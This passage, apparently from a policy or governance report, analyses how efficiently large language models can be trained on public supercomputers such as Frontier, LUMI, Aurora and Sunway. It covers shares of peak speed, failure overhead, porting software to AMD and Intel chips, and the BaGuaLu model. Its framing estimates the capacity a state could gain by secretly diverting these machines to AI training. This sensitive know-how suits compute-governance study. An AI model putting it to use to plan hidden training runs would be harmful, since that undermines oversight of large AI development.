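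That last result can't hold across the whole machine. A model makes one update per batch, whatever its size, and very large batches can make training diverge. Dash and colleagues put the largest batch used to train any open language model at 16 million tokens, or about 8,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens. Their recipe uses 1,600 sequences per copy of the model, and Frontier has room for 147 copies, so each batch would hold about 235,000 sequences. Dividing 8,000 sequences among 147 copies would leave 54 for each, and the 64 stages would spend more time idle than working. A team using the whole machine would need to split the model in a different way, with more data traffic.

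Singh and colleagues tried one. Their program, AxoNN, slices each multiplication along three dimensions, with data parallelism as a fourth, and predicts which arrangement will communicate least. They averaged the last eight of ten training steps and made the model larger as they added dies:

| Dies | Model size (parameters) | Speed (exaFLOPS) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5 billion | 0.04 | 41% |
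| 4,096 | 40 billion | 0.30 | 38% |
| 8,192 | 80 billion | 0.57 | 36% |
| 16,384 | 160 billion | 1.02 | 32% |
| 32,768 | 320 billion | 1.38 | 22% |

The final doubling of the number of dies increased the speed by only 35%. Two separate jobs of 16,384 dies would have reached about 2.0 exaFLOPS together, but they would have produced two models instead of one. Singh and colleagues also forecast how long training on two trillion tokens would take with 8,192 dies: 25.5 days for 80 billion parameters and 15 months for 640 billion. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the smaller model would run at 28% of peak and the larger one at about 12%. A forecast from a few steps is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that the 32% for a trillion parameters would hold in every program.

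Older and smaller tests mostly fall within the same range. Singh and colleagues estimate from published plots that FORGE, Oak Ridge's set of language models for science, trained at about 29% of peak on 2,048 dies. The model in that test had only 1.4 billion parameters.

The choice of splitting method can matter more than any of this. Xu and colleagues started from ZeRO-3, which suits Frontier badly because every die must collect weights over the slow links between nodes. ZeRO++, which compresses the data before sending it and keeps an extra copy of the weights in each node, was 40.5% faster. To match the hardware, their own scheme keeps each copy of the weights on the two dies of one chip and the gradients within one node, and spreads only the running averages and master weights across the whole job. On 384 dies (192 chips), it was up to 70.7% faster than ZeRO++ and 2.4 times as fast as ZeRO-3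 for models of up to 20 billion parameters. The loss curves looked much like ZeRO-3's over as many as 14 billion tokens, so the compression did no obvious harm. The scheme works best for models of up to about 36 billion parameters, since two dies must hold the weights.

Scientific models have produced the fastest runs on Frontier. *ORBIT* (Oak Ridge Base Foundation Model for Earth System Predictability, 2024) describes a climate model with 113 billion parameters that sustained up to 1.6 exaFLOPS. In its successor, *ORBIT-2*, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2025) reached 1.8 exaFLOPS training networks with up to 10 billion parameters to turn coarse climate data into detailed maps. They used 32,768 dies, so this was 29% of peak, compared with AxoNN's 22% on the same number. Their method cuts the map into overlapping tiles and gives each die its own tile, on the grounds that distant places hardly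 affect each other's detail. The 29% figure probably doesn't carry over to language models, because a word can depend on one thousands of words earlier.

Yin, Gopalakrishnan Meena and colleagues (2025) report in *Pixel-Resolved Long-Context Learning for Turbulence at Exascale* that their turbulence model did less well, reaching 1.1 exaFLOPS on 32,768 dies, or 18% of peak. The model has 176 million parameters and handles sequences of two million tokens. They count only the operations in attention, so the true speed is slightly higher. They also report a scaling efficiency of 94%, which means the program kept 94% of its speed per die as it grew from 256 dies to 32,768. At 256 dies it was already running at only 19% of peak.

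All of these are dense models, in which every token uses every weight. Many recent large language models are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some of the weights. *X-MoE* (2025) tested training methods for them on up to 1,024 Frontier dies. It left out pipeline parallelism because adding it would have required rewriting a lot of code, and because stages are hard to balance when work is uneven across experts. Applying the dense models' shares of peak to a mixture of experts on a much larger part of Frontier would be optimistic.

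### Models trained to completion

Yin and colleagues trained six language models, called MatGPT, on materials science papers, using 256 dies for each. The dataset had 15 billion tokens, which is tiny by current standards. In speed tests, the 1.7-billion-parameter version ran at just over 18 petaFLOPS (18 × 10^15 operations per second), or 37% of peak. The 6.7-billion-parameter version lost more speed to communication between dies, which took about 40% of the time with ZeRO-1.

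The training times imply a lower average. The smaller model took 4.1 hours to train and the larger 16.5. If each model went through the 15 billion tokens once, the usual six operations per parameter per token give about 40 TFLOPS per die for both, or 21% of peak. That count leaves out part of the attention work, so the real figure might be 23% or 24%. Start-up, testing, saving, or steps slower than those in the speed tests could account for the rest of the difference. Two passes over the data would also explain it, though the paper describes only one set of 15 billion tokens.

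Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained a larger model called Huginn, mostly in December 2024 (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, 2025). It has 3.5 billion parameters but runs the same few layers about 32 times per token on average, so it needs about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 32 billion. This suits Frontier well because the weights fit on one die and the dies exchange little data relative to the computing they do. On a single node, the program reached 109 TFLOPS per die, or 57% of peak.

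On 512 nodes (4,096 dies) it reached only 52 to 64 TFLOPS per die, or 27% to 33% of peak, depending on which nodes the team was given that day. Each step took about 15 seconds, compared with about 8 at the single-node speed. Message size explains only a small part of the difference. The gradients come to 7 GB in BF16, so averaging them means sending about 14 GB per die, which should take little more than a second at 12.5 GB per second. Slow transfers and dies waiting for the slowest one probably account for much of the rest.

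Standard training software also hung repeatedly on more than 128 to 256 nodes with the network settings needed for full speed. The team fixed this by writing their own routine, which sends data in packets of exactly 64 MB. They also abandoned two earlier runs because of how they had set up the model, not because of the hardware. The final run processed 795 billion tokens and took about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. That is about four times as many as the larger RedPajama model took on Summit and about a sixtieth of the 10^25 that Wasil and colleagues gave for the largest runs as of 2024. The finished model did about as well as the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo, an open model, on most standard tests.

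### Time lost to failures

A speed test of ten steps rarely meets a broken node, but a run of several months will meet many. In an ordinary training program a single failed node stops the whole job, because every die needs every other die's gradients. The program therefore saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its running averages, at regular intervals. After a failure it loads the last checkpoint and repeats whatever work came after it. The share of time lost is approximately

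**w/T + T/(2F) + r/F**

where w is the time to write a checkpoint, T the time between checkpoints, F the average time between failures and r the time to restart. The middle term has a 2 because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. Saving more often shrinks that term but increases the first, and the best compromise is T = √(2wF).

Suppose a Frontier node fails once every 6.4 years on average. With 9,408 nodes, the machine would have a failure every six hours. If a checkpoint takes five minutes to write and a restart takes half an hour, the best checkpoint interval for a job on the whole machine is one hour. Each day the job would spend 2 hours writing 24 checkpoints, lose 2 hours of work to four failures, and need 2 hours for restarts, a total of 6 hours out of 24.

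Smaller jobs have fewer nodes that can fail:

| Dies | Hours between failures | Best checkpoint interval | Time lost | Hours lost in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 55 | 3 hours | 6% | 140 |
| 32,768 | 14 | 1.5 hours | 15% | 320 |
| 75,264 | 6 | 1 hour | 25% | 540 |

The results depend a good deal on these assumed inputs. With twice the time between failures, or with checkpoints that take one minute instead of five, the loss on the whole machine drops from 25% to about 16%. The formula also assumes that nodes fail independently. The hangs that Geiping and colleagues encountered did not fit this assumption, since they were rare on small jobs and constant on large ones.

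Huginn's schedule allows a rough check of the table. Training ran in 21 segments of up to 12 hours, or at most 252 hours. At the reported speed of 1 to 1.2 million tokens per second, 795 billion tokens take between 184 and 221 hours. So between 12% and 27% of the time went to something other than training, or less if some segments were shorter than 12 hours. Based on the table, we would expect about 4% for a job of this size. Geiping and colleagues report no notable interruptions during the run, so much of the extra time was probably spent starting and stopping 21 times. Frontier's operators schedule many projects side by side, but a state that had taken over its own machine could avoid most of those restarts.

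### A range for the estimate

For a language model trained on up to about 16,000 of Frontier's dies, a reasonable estimate is 20% to 35% of peak, with 25% as the best single figure. The top of the range comes from the speed tests, minus a few percent for failures. Completed runs seem to have fallen near the middle, since Huginn did about 24% of the arithmetic its dies could have done at peak in 252 hours. For a single job on half the machine, 15% to 25% is more realistic, because the tests at that size reached only 18% to 29% before any lost time. Nobody has shown what a language model would reach on the whole of Frontier. These shares already include lost time, so an estimate of total compute should count every second of the training period, including breakdowns.

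At 20%, half of Frontier would supply about 10^25 operations in 90 days, roughly one of the largest training runs of 2024.

Commercial clusters reach a higher share of their peak. Among the tests that Singh and colleagues collected, a trillion-parameter model reached 52% of peak on 3,072 Nvidia A100s, compared with 32% for Dash and colleagues' model of the same size. A 530-billion-parameter model reached 36% on 3,360 A100s, and Google reported 45% on more than 50,000 of its own chips. These are also speed tests, so lost time would lower these percentages too.

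Much of Frontier's disadvantage comes from the chip. Singh and colleagues ran AxoNN on 4,096 A100s of Perlmutter, a public supercomputer in California, and reached 49% of peak, compared with 38% on 4,096 Frontier dies. Frontier was slightly ahead, at 58% to Perlmutter's 54%, when measured against the best speed each chip reached at plain matrix multiplication. The network matters more at larger sizes. MegaScale, the training system of the Chinese company ByteDance, ran 12,288 A100s at 55% of peak, or 2.2 exaFLOPS. AxoNN reached 1.4 exaFLOPS on 32,768 Frontier dies, which had over 60% more peak speed than ByteDance's cluster.

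## Training software on AMD and Intel machines

Part of the gap between Frontier and commercial clusters comes from software. Programmers usually write training software for Nvidia chips first, and it needs adapting before it runs well on AMD or Intel machines. El Capitan, Aurora and Frontier, the three American machines with the highest 16-bit peaks among those compared above, have no Nvidia GPUs.

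### From the model to the chip

When a training program multiplies a matrix of weights by a matrix of inputs, it passes the operation to a framework, nearly always PyTorch. The framework checks which chip holds the data and calls a maths library. The library picks a kernel, a small program that runs on the GPU, to suit the shape of the matrices. A compiler has turned that kernel into the chip's machine code. If the model is split across several GPUs, a communication library then combines their partial results.

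| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch | PyTorch with an Intel extension |
| Communication library | NCCL | RCCL | oneCCL |
| Maths libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN | rocBLAS, hipBLASLt, MIOpen | oneMKL, oneDNN |
| Language for kernels | CUDA | HIP | SYCL |

Nvidia's column as a whole is usually called CUDA, and AMD's is called ROCm. Another program, such as Megatron or DeepSpeed, often sits between the framework and the communication library and splits large models across GPUs. These programs contain hand-written CUDA kernels, which makes them harder to move than a model written in plain PyTorch.

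AMD has hidden much of the difference between its platform and Nvidia's from users. *From the NYU Ultracomputer to Modern Exascale* (2026) explains that PyTorch still calls an AMD chip "cuda", so a program that checks for a CUDA device on El Capitan gets "true". AMD also supplies tools that translate hand-written CUDA kernels into HIP, a step known as hipification.

Translated code usually runs, but it can be slow. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman et al., 2026) describes how Meta and AMD moved Meta's recommendation models to AMD's MI350X chip. Nvidia GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD GPUs in groups of 64, so a kernel that hard-codes 32 wastes capacity after translation. Kernels in which about a million threads each add to the same counter caused a worse problem. An Nvidia chip can merge these additions in one shared cache, while the MI350X's eight compute dies must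 coordinate on every addition. Under high contention, these kernels ran more than ten times slower on the MI350X than on Nvidia's B200.

The fix was to have each block of 1,024 threads sum its counts in local memory, through ten rounds of pairwise addition, and then have one thread add the block's total to the global count. This cut global additions from about a million to about a thousand. In one test, the time fell from 9.0 to 2.1 milliseconds.

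AMD's communication library, RCCL, was at first about half as fast as Nvidia's. One of its protocols wrote data in 128-byte pieces, each of which spanned two of AMD's 64-byte cache lines. Switching to 64-byte packets, with 56 bytes of data and 8 of control flags, doubled the speed of some operations. With this and other changes, Zhang and colleagues brought RCCL to within 10 to 15% of the speed of Nvidia's library.

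### The LUMI models

The early work on AMD supercomputers took place partly on Frontier and partly on LUMI, a European machine in Kajaani, Finland. LUMI's main GPU section has 2,978 nodes with the same MI250X chips as Frontier. In *FinGPT*, Luukkonen, Komulainen and colleagues (2023) ported the version of Megatron-DeepSpeed that had produced BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model, to ROCm, including its CUDA kernels. They also needed a HIP version of a plugin that connects RCCL to LUMI's network. On up to 1,536 dies, they trained seven Finnish models with up to 13 billion parameters and continued training BLOOM on a mix that included Finnish text.

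The second project on LUMI skipped most of that work by reusing the FinGPT code. Luukkonen, Burdge and colleagues (2024) note in *Poro 34B and the Blessing of Multilinguality* that most open training software is made primarily for Nvidia hardware. Poro has 34 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens with 1,024 dies, which takes 66 days at the reported 174,378 tokens per second.

The reported speed was 49.6 petaFLOPS, or 25% of peak, but counting six operations per parameter per token gives only 36 petaFLOPS, or 18%. The difference probably comes from activation checkpointing, which saves memory by throwing away intermediate results and computing them again later. Since this recomputation adds nothing to the model, 18% is the better figure to compare with the estimates for Frontier, and it falls just below their range of 20% to 35%. Training Poro took about 2 × 10^23 useful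 operations, slightly more than training Huginn did.

LUMI's users now need fewer special software versions. *Pretraining Finnish ModernBERTs* (2025) describes a set of smaller language models trained on 64 dies with ordinary releases of PyTorch and a standard attention library. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes training a single model of 0.6 billion parameters across an Nvidia machine in the Netherlands and either LUMI or Frontier. The AMD machines ran torchtitan, Meta's PyTorch training library, from a ROCm container. The main oddity on Frontier was a proxy server that cut off long-lived network connections.

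Ordinary PyTorch still leaves a lot of the hardware idle. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that replaces the arithmetic with a pause lasting as long as the arithmetic would take at the chip's advertised speeds. On one LUMI node, a real PyTorch program took about 2.5 times as long as the benchmark. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since a real model does many small operations that the benchmark leaves out.

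### ZAYA1

The most favourable account of AMD's software comes from Zyphra, an American AI company that trained a model called ZAYA1 on MI300X chips in 2025. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) calls the hardware and network "production-ready for frontier-scale training". The paper, which has three AMD employees among its authors, also reports that a basic version of Megatron "mostly worked out of the box".

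They still wrote some of their own kernels. A direct HIP translation of Nvidia's kernel for layer normalisation, which rescales the values between layers, was too slow, so they replaced it with one that does the rescaling and a neighbouring addition in a single pass. Their optimizer, Muon, also needed new kernels. Muon repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose, and the result is always symmetric about its diagonal. Their kernel calculates one half and copies it to the other, which saves about half the arithmetic.

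AMD's maths libraries contain many algorithms for the same matrix multiplication. To tune performance, Zyphra tested them on the matrix shapes in its model and stored the fastest in lookup tables. It also changed the model's dimensions to ones that ran well on the chip.

The links between GPUs also work differently from Nvidia's. In an Nvidia server with a central switch, two GPUs can exchange data at full speed. The eight MI300X chips in a node are instead linked directly to one another at 64 GB per second, so each GPU in a group of n gets (n − 1) × 64 GB per second, which is 448 GB per second in a group of eight but only 64 in a pair. Splitting a model between two GPUs would therefore be a poor choice on the MI300X, though it is reasonable on Nvidia hardware, and Zyphra's rule was to split work across a whole node or not at all.

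Most of the faults the team met were in the hardware. Network links occasionally reset themselves and froze the run for 60 to 200 seconds, which crashed it unless the software was set to wait. About once a week the training loss jumped, until the team traced the jumps to one GPU that was silently corrupting data.

ZAYA1 performs about as well as Qwen3-4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on several standard tests. But the "frontier-scale" claim is an extrapolation from a small model. ZAYA1 has 8.3 billion parameters and uses about 760 million of them per token, plus a large output layer. Training it on some 12 trillion tokens therefore took roughly 10^23 operations, half as many as Poro and about one four-hundredth of what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took in 2024.

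Meta's experience is better evidence for scale, though on newer chips and mostly for a different kind of model. Zhang and colleagues report production training of recommendation models on tens of thousands of MI350X chips, at 101% of the B200's average speed. The comparison is not at equal power, because Meta runs its B200s at 750 watts and its MI350Xs at 1,000. Meta has also trained language models on clusters of more than 2,000 MI350Xs but has not yet published speeds for those runs.

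### Optimus on Aurora

Intel's chips have far fewer users, and nearly all the public evidence on them at this scale comes from Aurora. Each of Aurora's GPUs has two tiles, which software treats as separate devices, as it does Frontier's dies. The machine has 127,488 tiles in total. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes how four Intel engineers wrote their own training library, Optimus, and used it to train a family of models called Mula.

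All the Mula models except the smallest are mixtures of experts. In the 7-billion-parameter version, each layer has 64 experts, and a small router sends each token to eight of them.

| Model | Parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Speedup from custom code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mula-1B | 1.3 billion | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | not applicable |
| Mula-7B-A1B | 6.9 billion | 1.3 billion | 4 trillion | 1.71 |
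| Mula-20B-A2B | 20 billion | 2.4 billion | 100 billion | 1.35 |
| Mula-100B-A7B | 100 billion | 7.6 billion | 100 billion | 1.41 |
| Mula-220B-A10B | 220 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion | 1.51 |

All five trained on 256 nodes, or 3,072 tiles. Each of the two smaller models went through the whole dataset, which took about 3 × 10^22 operations. The three larger ones stopped after 100 billion tokens because they were meant to show that Optimus could split models of that size. Even the largest used only about 6 × 10^21 operations.

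A new training library can contain mistakes that slow a model's learning without causing a crash. To check Optimus for such mistakes, Vooturi and colleagues used it to train Mula-7B-A1B on the same data and with nearly the same recipe as OLMoE, an open model of the same design from the Allen Institute for AI. Mula averaged 67.0 on nine standard tests and OLMoE 68.5, and their scores rose in much the same way during training. OLMoE went through the data 1.3 times and Mula only once, so a slightly lower score is expected. These results are good evidence that Optimus performs the training calculations correctly.

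The speedups came from two pieces of custom code. The first replaced the expert layers in the standard version from Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. It joins the weights of all the experts on a tile and runs them in a single kernel, instead of running many small multiplications one after another. For Mula-7B-A1B, this made the forward and backward passes 2.83 times as fast and overall training 1.71 times as fast. The gain was smaller for larger models, whose experts are spread over the 12 tiles of a node and must exchange tokens. The second was an optimizer that avoids storing 12 copies of the parts shared by all experts. It sped up the 20-billion-parameter model most, by a factor of 1.19, and the largest model hardly at all.

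Sending every token to all 12 tiles was faster than sending each token only to the tiles that hold its experts, even though it moves more data. Vooturi and colleagues attribute this to Intel's oneCCL library, which handles the regular communication pattern of the first method more efficiently than the irregular pattern of the second.

They then ran the largest model on 384 to 12,288 tiles, increasing the batch size with the number of tiles. Speed per tile fell by 3% at 768 tiles and by about 10% at 1,536, then stayed roughly level. The slowdown was similar when they forced every expert to receive the same number of tokens, so uneven work among experts was not the cause.

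That is a good result, but 12,288 tiles are less than a tenth of Aurora. The result is also relative to the 384-tile run, and that run's share of peak performance is unknown because the engineers published no speeds in FLOPS or tokens per second. The turbulence model on Frontier also scaled well, but from a low share of peak.

Optimus also has several defences against failure:

- It keeps two full checkpoints and always overwrites the older one, so a crash in the middle of saving leaves one intact.
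- It regularly saves the weights alone, in an eighth of the space. If training starts to diverge, the team can go back to an earlier set of weights and restart the optimizer from zero, which they found did no significant harm.
- It reads the model from disk once and broadcasts it, because thousands of tiles loading the same file had made the file system hang.
- It starts with a few spare nodes. When a node crashes, or begins to produce invalid numbers without crashing, the run restarts automatically with a spare in its place.

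The last feature would help anyone running a long job unattended. Four people built the whole library.

### AuroraGPT and AERIS

Argonne National Laboratory, which operates Aurora, has its own language-model project. An early TechRadar article, *The GPT to rule them all*, described a model with a trillion parameters. Argonne's case study, *AuroraGPT*, gives a target range of 8 billion to more than 400 billion parameters. The models Argonne has reported training are much smaller. Foreman (2025), in a talk also titled *AuroraGPT*, showed a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens with 64 nodes, and a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 7 trillion tokens, once with 256 nodes and once with 520. Each run used about 8 × 10^22 operations, more than twice as many as the longest Mula run.

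Argonne's team adapted Megatron-DeepSpeed instead of writing a new library. They resized the inner layers of Meta's Llama 3 to suit Intel's chips and fixed instabilities that appeared in early runs. At each launch, the program also took an hour to work out the order in which to read 2 trillion tokens, because the original code ran on a single device. This added an hour to every attempt to find a bug at scale. A parallel version takes two minutes.

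Foreman lists the remaining difficulties as new hardware, frameworks that lack native support for it (though this is improving), and a network and file system that become unpredictable on thousands of nodes. Other users' jobs make the file system problems worse. *AuroraGPT* (Thakur, 2025), another Argonne talk, describes a plan to move gradually from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion. The project also had to assemble its own scientific data, so Intel's software alone doesn't explain the slow progress.

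In Aurora's fastest published training run, the weather model *AERIS* sustained 10.2 exaFLOPS in BF16 on 120,960 tiles, more than five times the best result on Frontier. That is 84 TFLOPS per tile, or about 37% of the 229-TFLOPS peak used for Aurora above and 20% of the peak at Intel's full advertised clock speed. Other sizes of the model reached between 48 and 63 TFLOPS per tile. The same code ran on 8,064 of LUMI's dies at 35% of peak, so one PyTorch program can do well on both AMD and Intel chips. However, the program communicates while it computes on Aurora, and attempts to do this on other systems ended in hangs and deadlocks.

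Like ORBIT-2, AERIS benefits from working on maps that can be divided into pieces, so its speed may not carry over to language models. But it does show that Intel's kernels and communication library can run one training job across almost the whole machine.

### How much the software holds a state back

This record may mean that software will keep these machines well below their theoretical capacity. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the MI300X lags behind the H100 and reached only about 620 TFLOPS in an independent test, less than half its advertised speed. It attributes this to ROCm. If El Capitan's closely related chips have the same problem, its low HPL-MxP score of 38% of peak is less surprising.

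Power limits, rather than software, may explain some of that gap. *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (2026) puts the gap between peak and achievable speed on earlier AMD chips at 44 to 70%, and links it to power limits that slow the chips during long stretches of matrix multiplication. Better kernels can't remove a power limit, so El Capitan may never reach the shares of peak speed seen on Nvidia clusters.

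The work also continues after the first port, because each ROCm release changes the speed of the kernels, and new optimizers and kinds of model need new ones, as Muon did at Zyphra and mixtures of experts did at Intel. Newer chips also get better software support. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a framework for further training of already trained models, natively supports four AMD chips, starting with the MI300X, and runs tests on AMD hardware for every proposed code change. FP8 works only on the MI350X and MI355X. The supported chips don't include Frontier's MI250X or El Capitan's MI300A.

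The evidence better supports the other reading, that a state could do the porting work once and then get on with training. The custom code on Aurora made training 1.35 to 1.71 times as fast, and Meta got up to 1.5 times the speed of a direct port. A team that got its programs running but skipped this tuning would lose roughly a quarter to two-fifths of its speed, which is much less than the uncertainty about how much of the machine it could obtain. The FinGPT port also worked for Poro with little further effort. Zhang and colleagues now use AI agents to compile the translated code, fix errors until it builds, and write substitutes for missing libraries. As such tools improve, porting should take fewer months of expert labour.

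A bigger obstacle is that a state training in secret on American chips might have to manage without the chip makers' help. AMD employees co-wrote the FinGPT, ZAYA1 and Meta papers, and Optimus is entirely Intel's work. ROCm is largely open source, though, so the state's engineers could at least read and change the code themselves. They could also adapt the training software openly, years before the government diverted any computing time, because adapting such software to a science machine is a normal research project, as AuroraGPT is.

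An estimate of covert capacity on AMD machines should not include an extra discount for immature software, because the shares of peak measured on Frontier and LUMI already include its effect. Aurora is harder to judge because nobody has published language-model training speeds for it. A guess of 15% to 30% of its 29.2-exaFLOPS peak would fit the AERIS results and allow for the extra communication. Even at 15%, the whole machine could perform 10^25 operations in 26 days.

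## Training on Sunway and Fugaku

The newer Sunway machine in China and Fugaku in Japan have no GPUs. They use domestically designed processors intended mainly for simulation. Their peak 16-bit performance is low, at 5.7 and 2.1 exaFLOPS, equivalent to about 5,800 and 2,200 H100s. Even so, one of the most widely repeated claims about AI on a supercomputer is that Chinese scientists trained a "brain-scale" model with 174 trillion parameters on the Sunway machine.

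### Sunway's processor and network

Each Sunway node has one SW26010-Pro processor with six core groups. Each core group has one management core, which handles communication and assigns work, and 64 compute cores, which do the arithmetic. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulation of a quantum computer that ran on 107,520 of these nodes. It reports that each core group has 16 GB of ordinary DDR4 memory with a bandwidth of 51.2 GB per second, or 96 GB and 307 GB per second for the node. Each compute core also has 256 KB of fast memory. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a paper on simulating reactor steel, gives the same node count, which would put the 16-bit peak at 5.9 exaFLOPS instead of 5.7.

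To reach its FP16 peak of about 55 TFLOPS, a node must do 180 operations for every byte it moves to or from memory. As on Frontier, many steps in training fall far short of this. Adding two lists of FP16 numbers moves six bytes per addition, so memory bandwidth limits the node to about 51 billion additions per second, a tenth of a percent of its peak. Memory bandwidth also limits weight updates.

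Matrix multiplication does much better because it uses each number many times. Suppose a compute core multiplies blocks of 209 by 209 numbers, the largest size at which three blocks fit in its 256 KB of fast memory. If the result block stays in place, each multiplication loads about 175 KB and does 18 million operations, or 104 per byte, so the core could reach at most 58% of its peak. If all 64 cores in a group pool their fast memory, the blocks can be eight times as wide, and the program does more than 800 operations per byte. Memory speed then no longer limits the program, but programmers have to write the code that moves every block between cores.

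The table compares the chip with three others. The last column is the number of operations a program must do per byte to reach the 16-bit peak.

| Chip | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 16-bit peak (TFLOPS) | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SW26010-Pro (Sunway) | 96 | 0.31 | 55 | 180 |
| MI250X, one die (Frontier) | 64 | 1.6 | 191.5 | 120 |
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 990 | 300 |
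| A64FX (Fugaku) | 32 | 1.02 | 13.5 | 13 |

Sunway's memory is very slow, but so is its processor, and the H100 must do even more operations per byte of memory traffic to reach its peak speed. So memory bandwidth alone probably doesn't explain why Sunway trains at a much lower share of its peak than commercial GPU clusters do. The processor can run fast when a program rarely needs data from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' simulation sustained 4.4 exaFLOPS in mixed precision, about three quarters of the 16-bit peak, by cutting the problem into pieces that each fit on two core groups.

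Nodes need data from other nodes at every training step. Sunway's nodes communicate at full speed within groups of 256, called supernodes, but the bandwidth between groups is only 3/16 of that. If all 256 nodes in a supernode send data outside it at once, their combined bandwidth equals that of 48 nodes at full speed.

### BaGuaLu

*BaGuaLu* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the only published attempt to train a language-style model on nearly the whole Sunway machine. The project, from Tsinghua University in Beijing, used mixture-of-experts models on 96,000 nodes. These models suit Sunway because adding experts takes more memory but no more arithmetic per token, and Sunway has far more memory relative to its speed than GPU machines do. It has about 1.7 GB per TFLOPS of 16-bit peak, compared with 0.3 GB on Frontier.

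At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 14.5 trillion parameters needs 232 TB, which is the memory of about 2,400 nodes, or ten supernodes. Many tokens have to cross the slow links between supernodes to reach their experts. Ma and colleagues therefore divided the experts among the nodes of a group, which send tokens to one another, and trained several such groups in data parallel. Larger groups have room for more experts but send more tokens over the slow links.

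The program also has to balance the load, because if the router sends too many tokens to one node, all the others wait. In *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Tsinghua's later work on GPUs, the imbalance stayed below 1.2 times the average load in 97.1% of training steps but reached up to 2.6 times in the rest. Such a spike can also exhaust a GPU's memory and crash the job, and each restart took 284 seconds, about 16 times as long as a normal step.

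BaGuaLu also set the precision layer by layer, using FP16 where the model tolerated it and FP32 elsewhere. FP32 runs at a quarter of the FP16 speed on Sunway, so keeping a tenth of the operations in FP32 makes the arithmetic take 30% longer than using FP16 throughout. The team wrote more than 60,000 lines of custom operators, the Sunway counterpart of GPU kernels.

The 14.5-trillion-parameter model ran at 1.002 exaFLOPS on 96,000 nodes, about 19% of their FP16 peak of 5.3 exaFLOPS. AxoNN reached 22% of peak on 32,768 Frontier dies, and Zhai and colleagues report 35% for a model with 1.04 trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs.

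Failures would bring the average over a run of several months below 19% of peak. If each Sunway node failed once every 6.4 years, like the Frontier nodes in the earlier example, one of the 96,000 would fail every 35 minutes, and a job that takes half an hour to restart would make almost no progress. The failure rate is probably lower, since a Sunway node has one processor and a Frontier node has five. At a fifth of the Frontier rate, there would be 2.9 hours between failures. The job would then lose about 41% of its time with the slow checkpoints and restarts assumed earlier, or 14% if a checkpoint took one minute and a restart five. It would average 11% to 16% of peak, and 10^25 operations would take between 130 and 200 days.

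### The 174-trillion-parameter model

The "brain-scale" headline came from a second result. Ma and colleagues wrote that their system could train the 14.5-trillion-parameter model at over 1 exaFLOPS and had "the capability" to train one with 174 trillion parameters, which rivals the number of synapses in a human brain. News reports didn't distinguish this capability from a completed training run, and Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* said that scientists had trained the larger model.

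The larger figure, 174 trillion parameters, mostly reflects how much memory the machine has. At 16 bytes each, the parameters take 2.8 petabytes, and the 96,000 nodes have 9.2 petabytes. The model therefore fits with plenty of room for intermediate results, and the machine can run training steps on it, but this doesn't show that the machine could train the model to perform well.

Recent mixtures of experts give a sense of how long that would take. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them for each token, or about 3%. Suppose the Sunway models used the same proportion and trained on 12 trillion tokens, as many as Zyphra used for the much smaller ZAYA1. At six operations per parameter used, per token:

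| Model | Parameters used per token | Operations for the full run | Time at 1.002 exaFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.5 trillion parameters | 0.45 trillion | 3.3 × 10^25 | about a year |
| 174 trillion parameters | 5.5 trillion | 3.9 × 10^26 | 12 years |

These times leave out failures and assume that the larger model would run as fast as the smaller one, which is optimistic because much more traffic would cross between supernodes. A designer could shorten the run by having each token use a smaller share of the weights, but each expert would then learn from fewer tokens. If a token used one weight in ten thousand, the average expert would see 1.2 billion of the 12 trillion tokens, which is very little text for a language model. No finished model of either size seems to have followed.

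BaGuaLu's speed is the useful result for a covert program, because it shows that one training job can run across nearly the whole machine. Its parameter counts are almost no guide to how capable a model the machine could produce.

### AI on Sunway since 2022

Nobody seems to have published a completed training run of a large language model on Sunway since BaGuaLu, but researchers have kept improving the software. *SwFormer* (2025) describes a framework for running large models faster on the SW26010-Pro. Earlier work had mostly sped up matrix multiplication within a single core group, and splitting one operation efficiently across all six was still an open problem. Other researchers have adapted FlashAttention, a memory-saving way of computing attention that is routine on GPUs. The basic parts of a training program were still under development several years after the machine started work,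 but a state that wanted to use them would now have a better starting point than the BaGuaLu team did.

Scientists have also trained neural networks there for other purposes. The largest run used 37 million cores to train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to describe the electrons in a molecule. *Neural Networks Learn Quantum Chemistry at Exascale* (Prickett, 2025), an article for the storage company VAST Data, reports that the run kept 92% of its efficiency when more processors worked on the same problem and 98% when the problem grew with the machine. These figures measure scaling, not the share of the machine's peak speed that the run reached.

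Guo and colleagues' rocket-engine simulation reached 1.18 exaFLOPS in mixed FP16 on 98,304 Sunway nodes, or 21.8% of peak, although it runs neural networks that were already trained. The networks replace the slowest chemistry calculations, and the rest of the program solves fluid equations, which need a lot of memory traffic. One problem was that the processor has no special hardware for functions such as exponentials, which language models also need in every attention layer.

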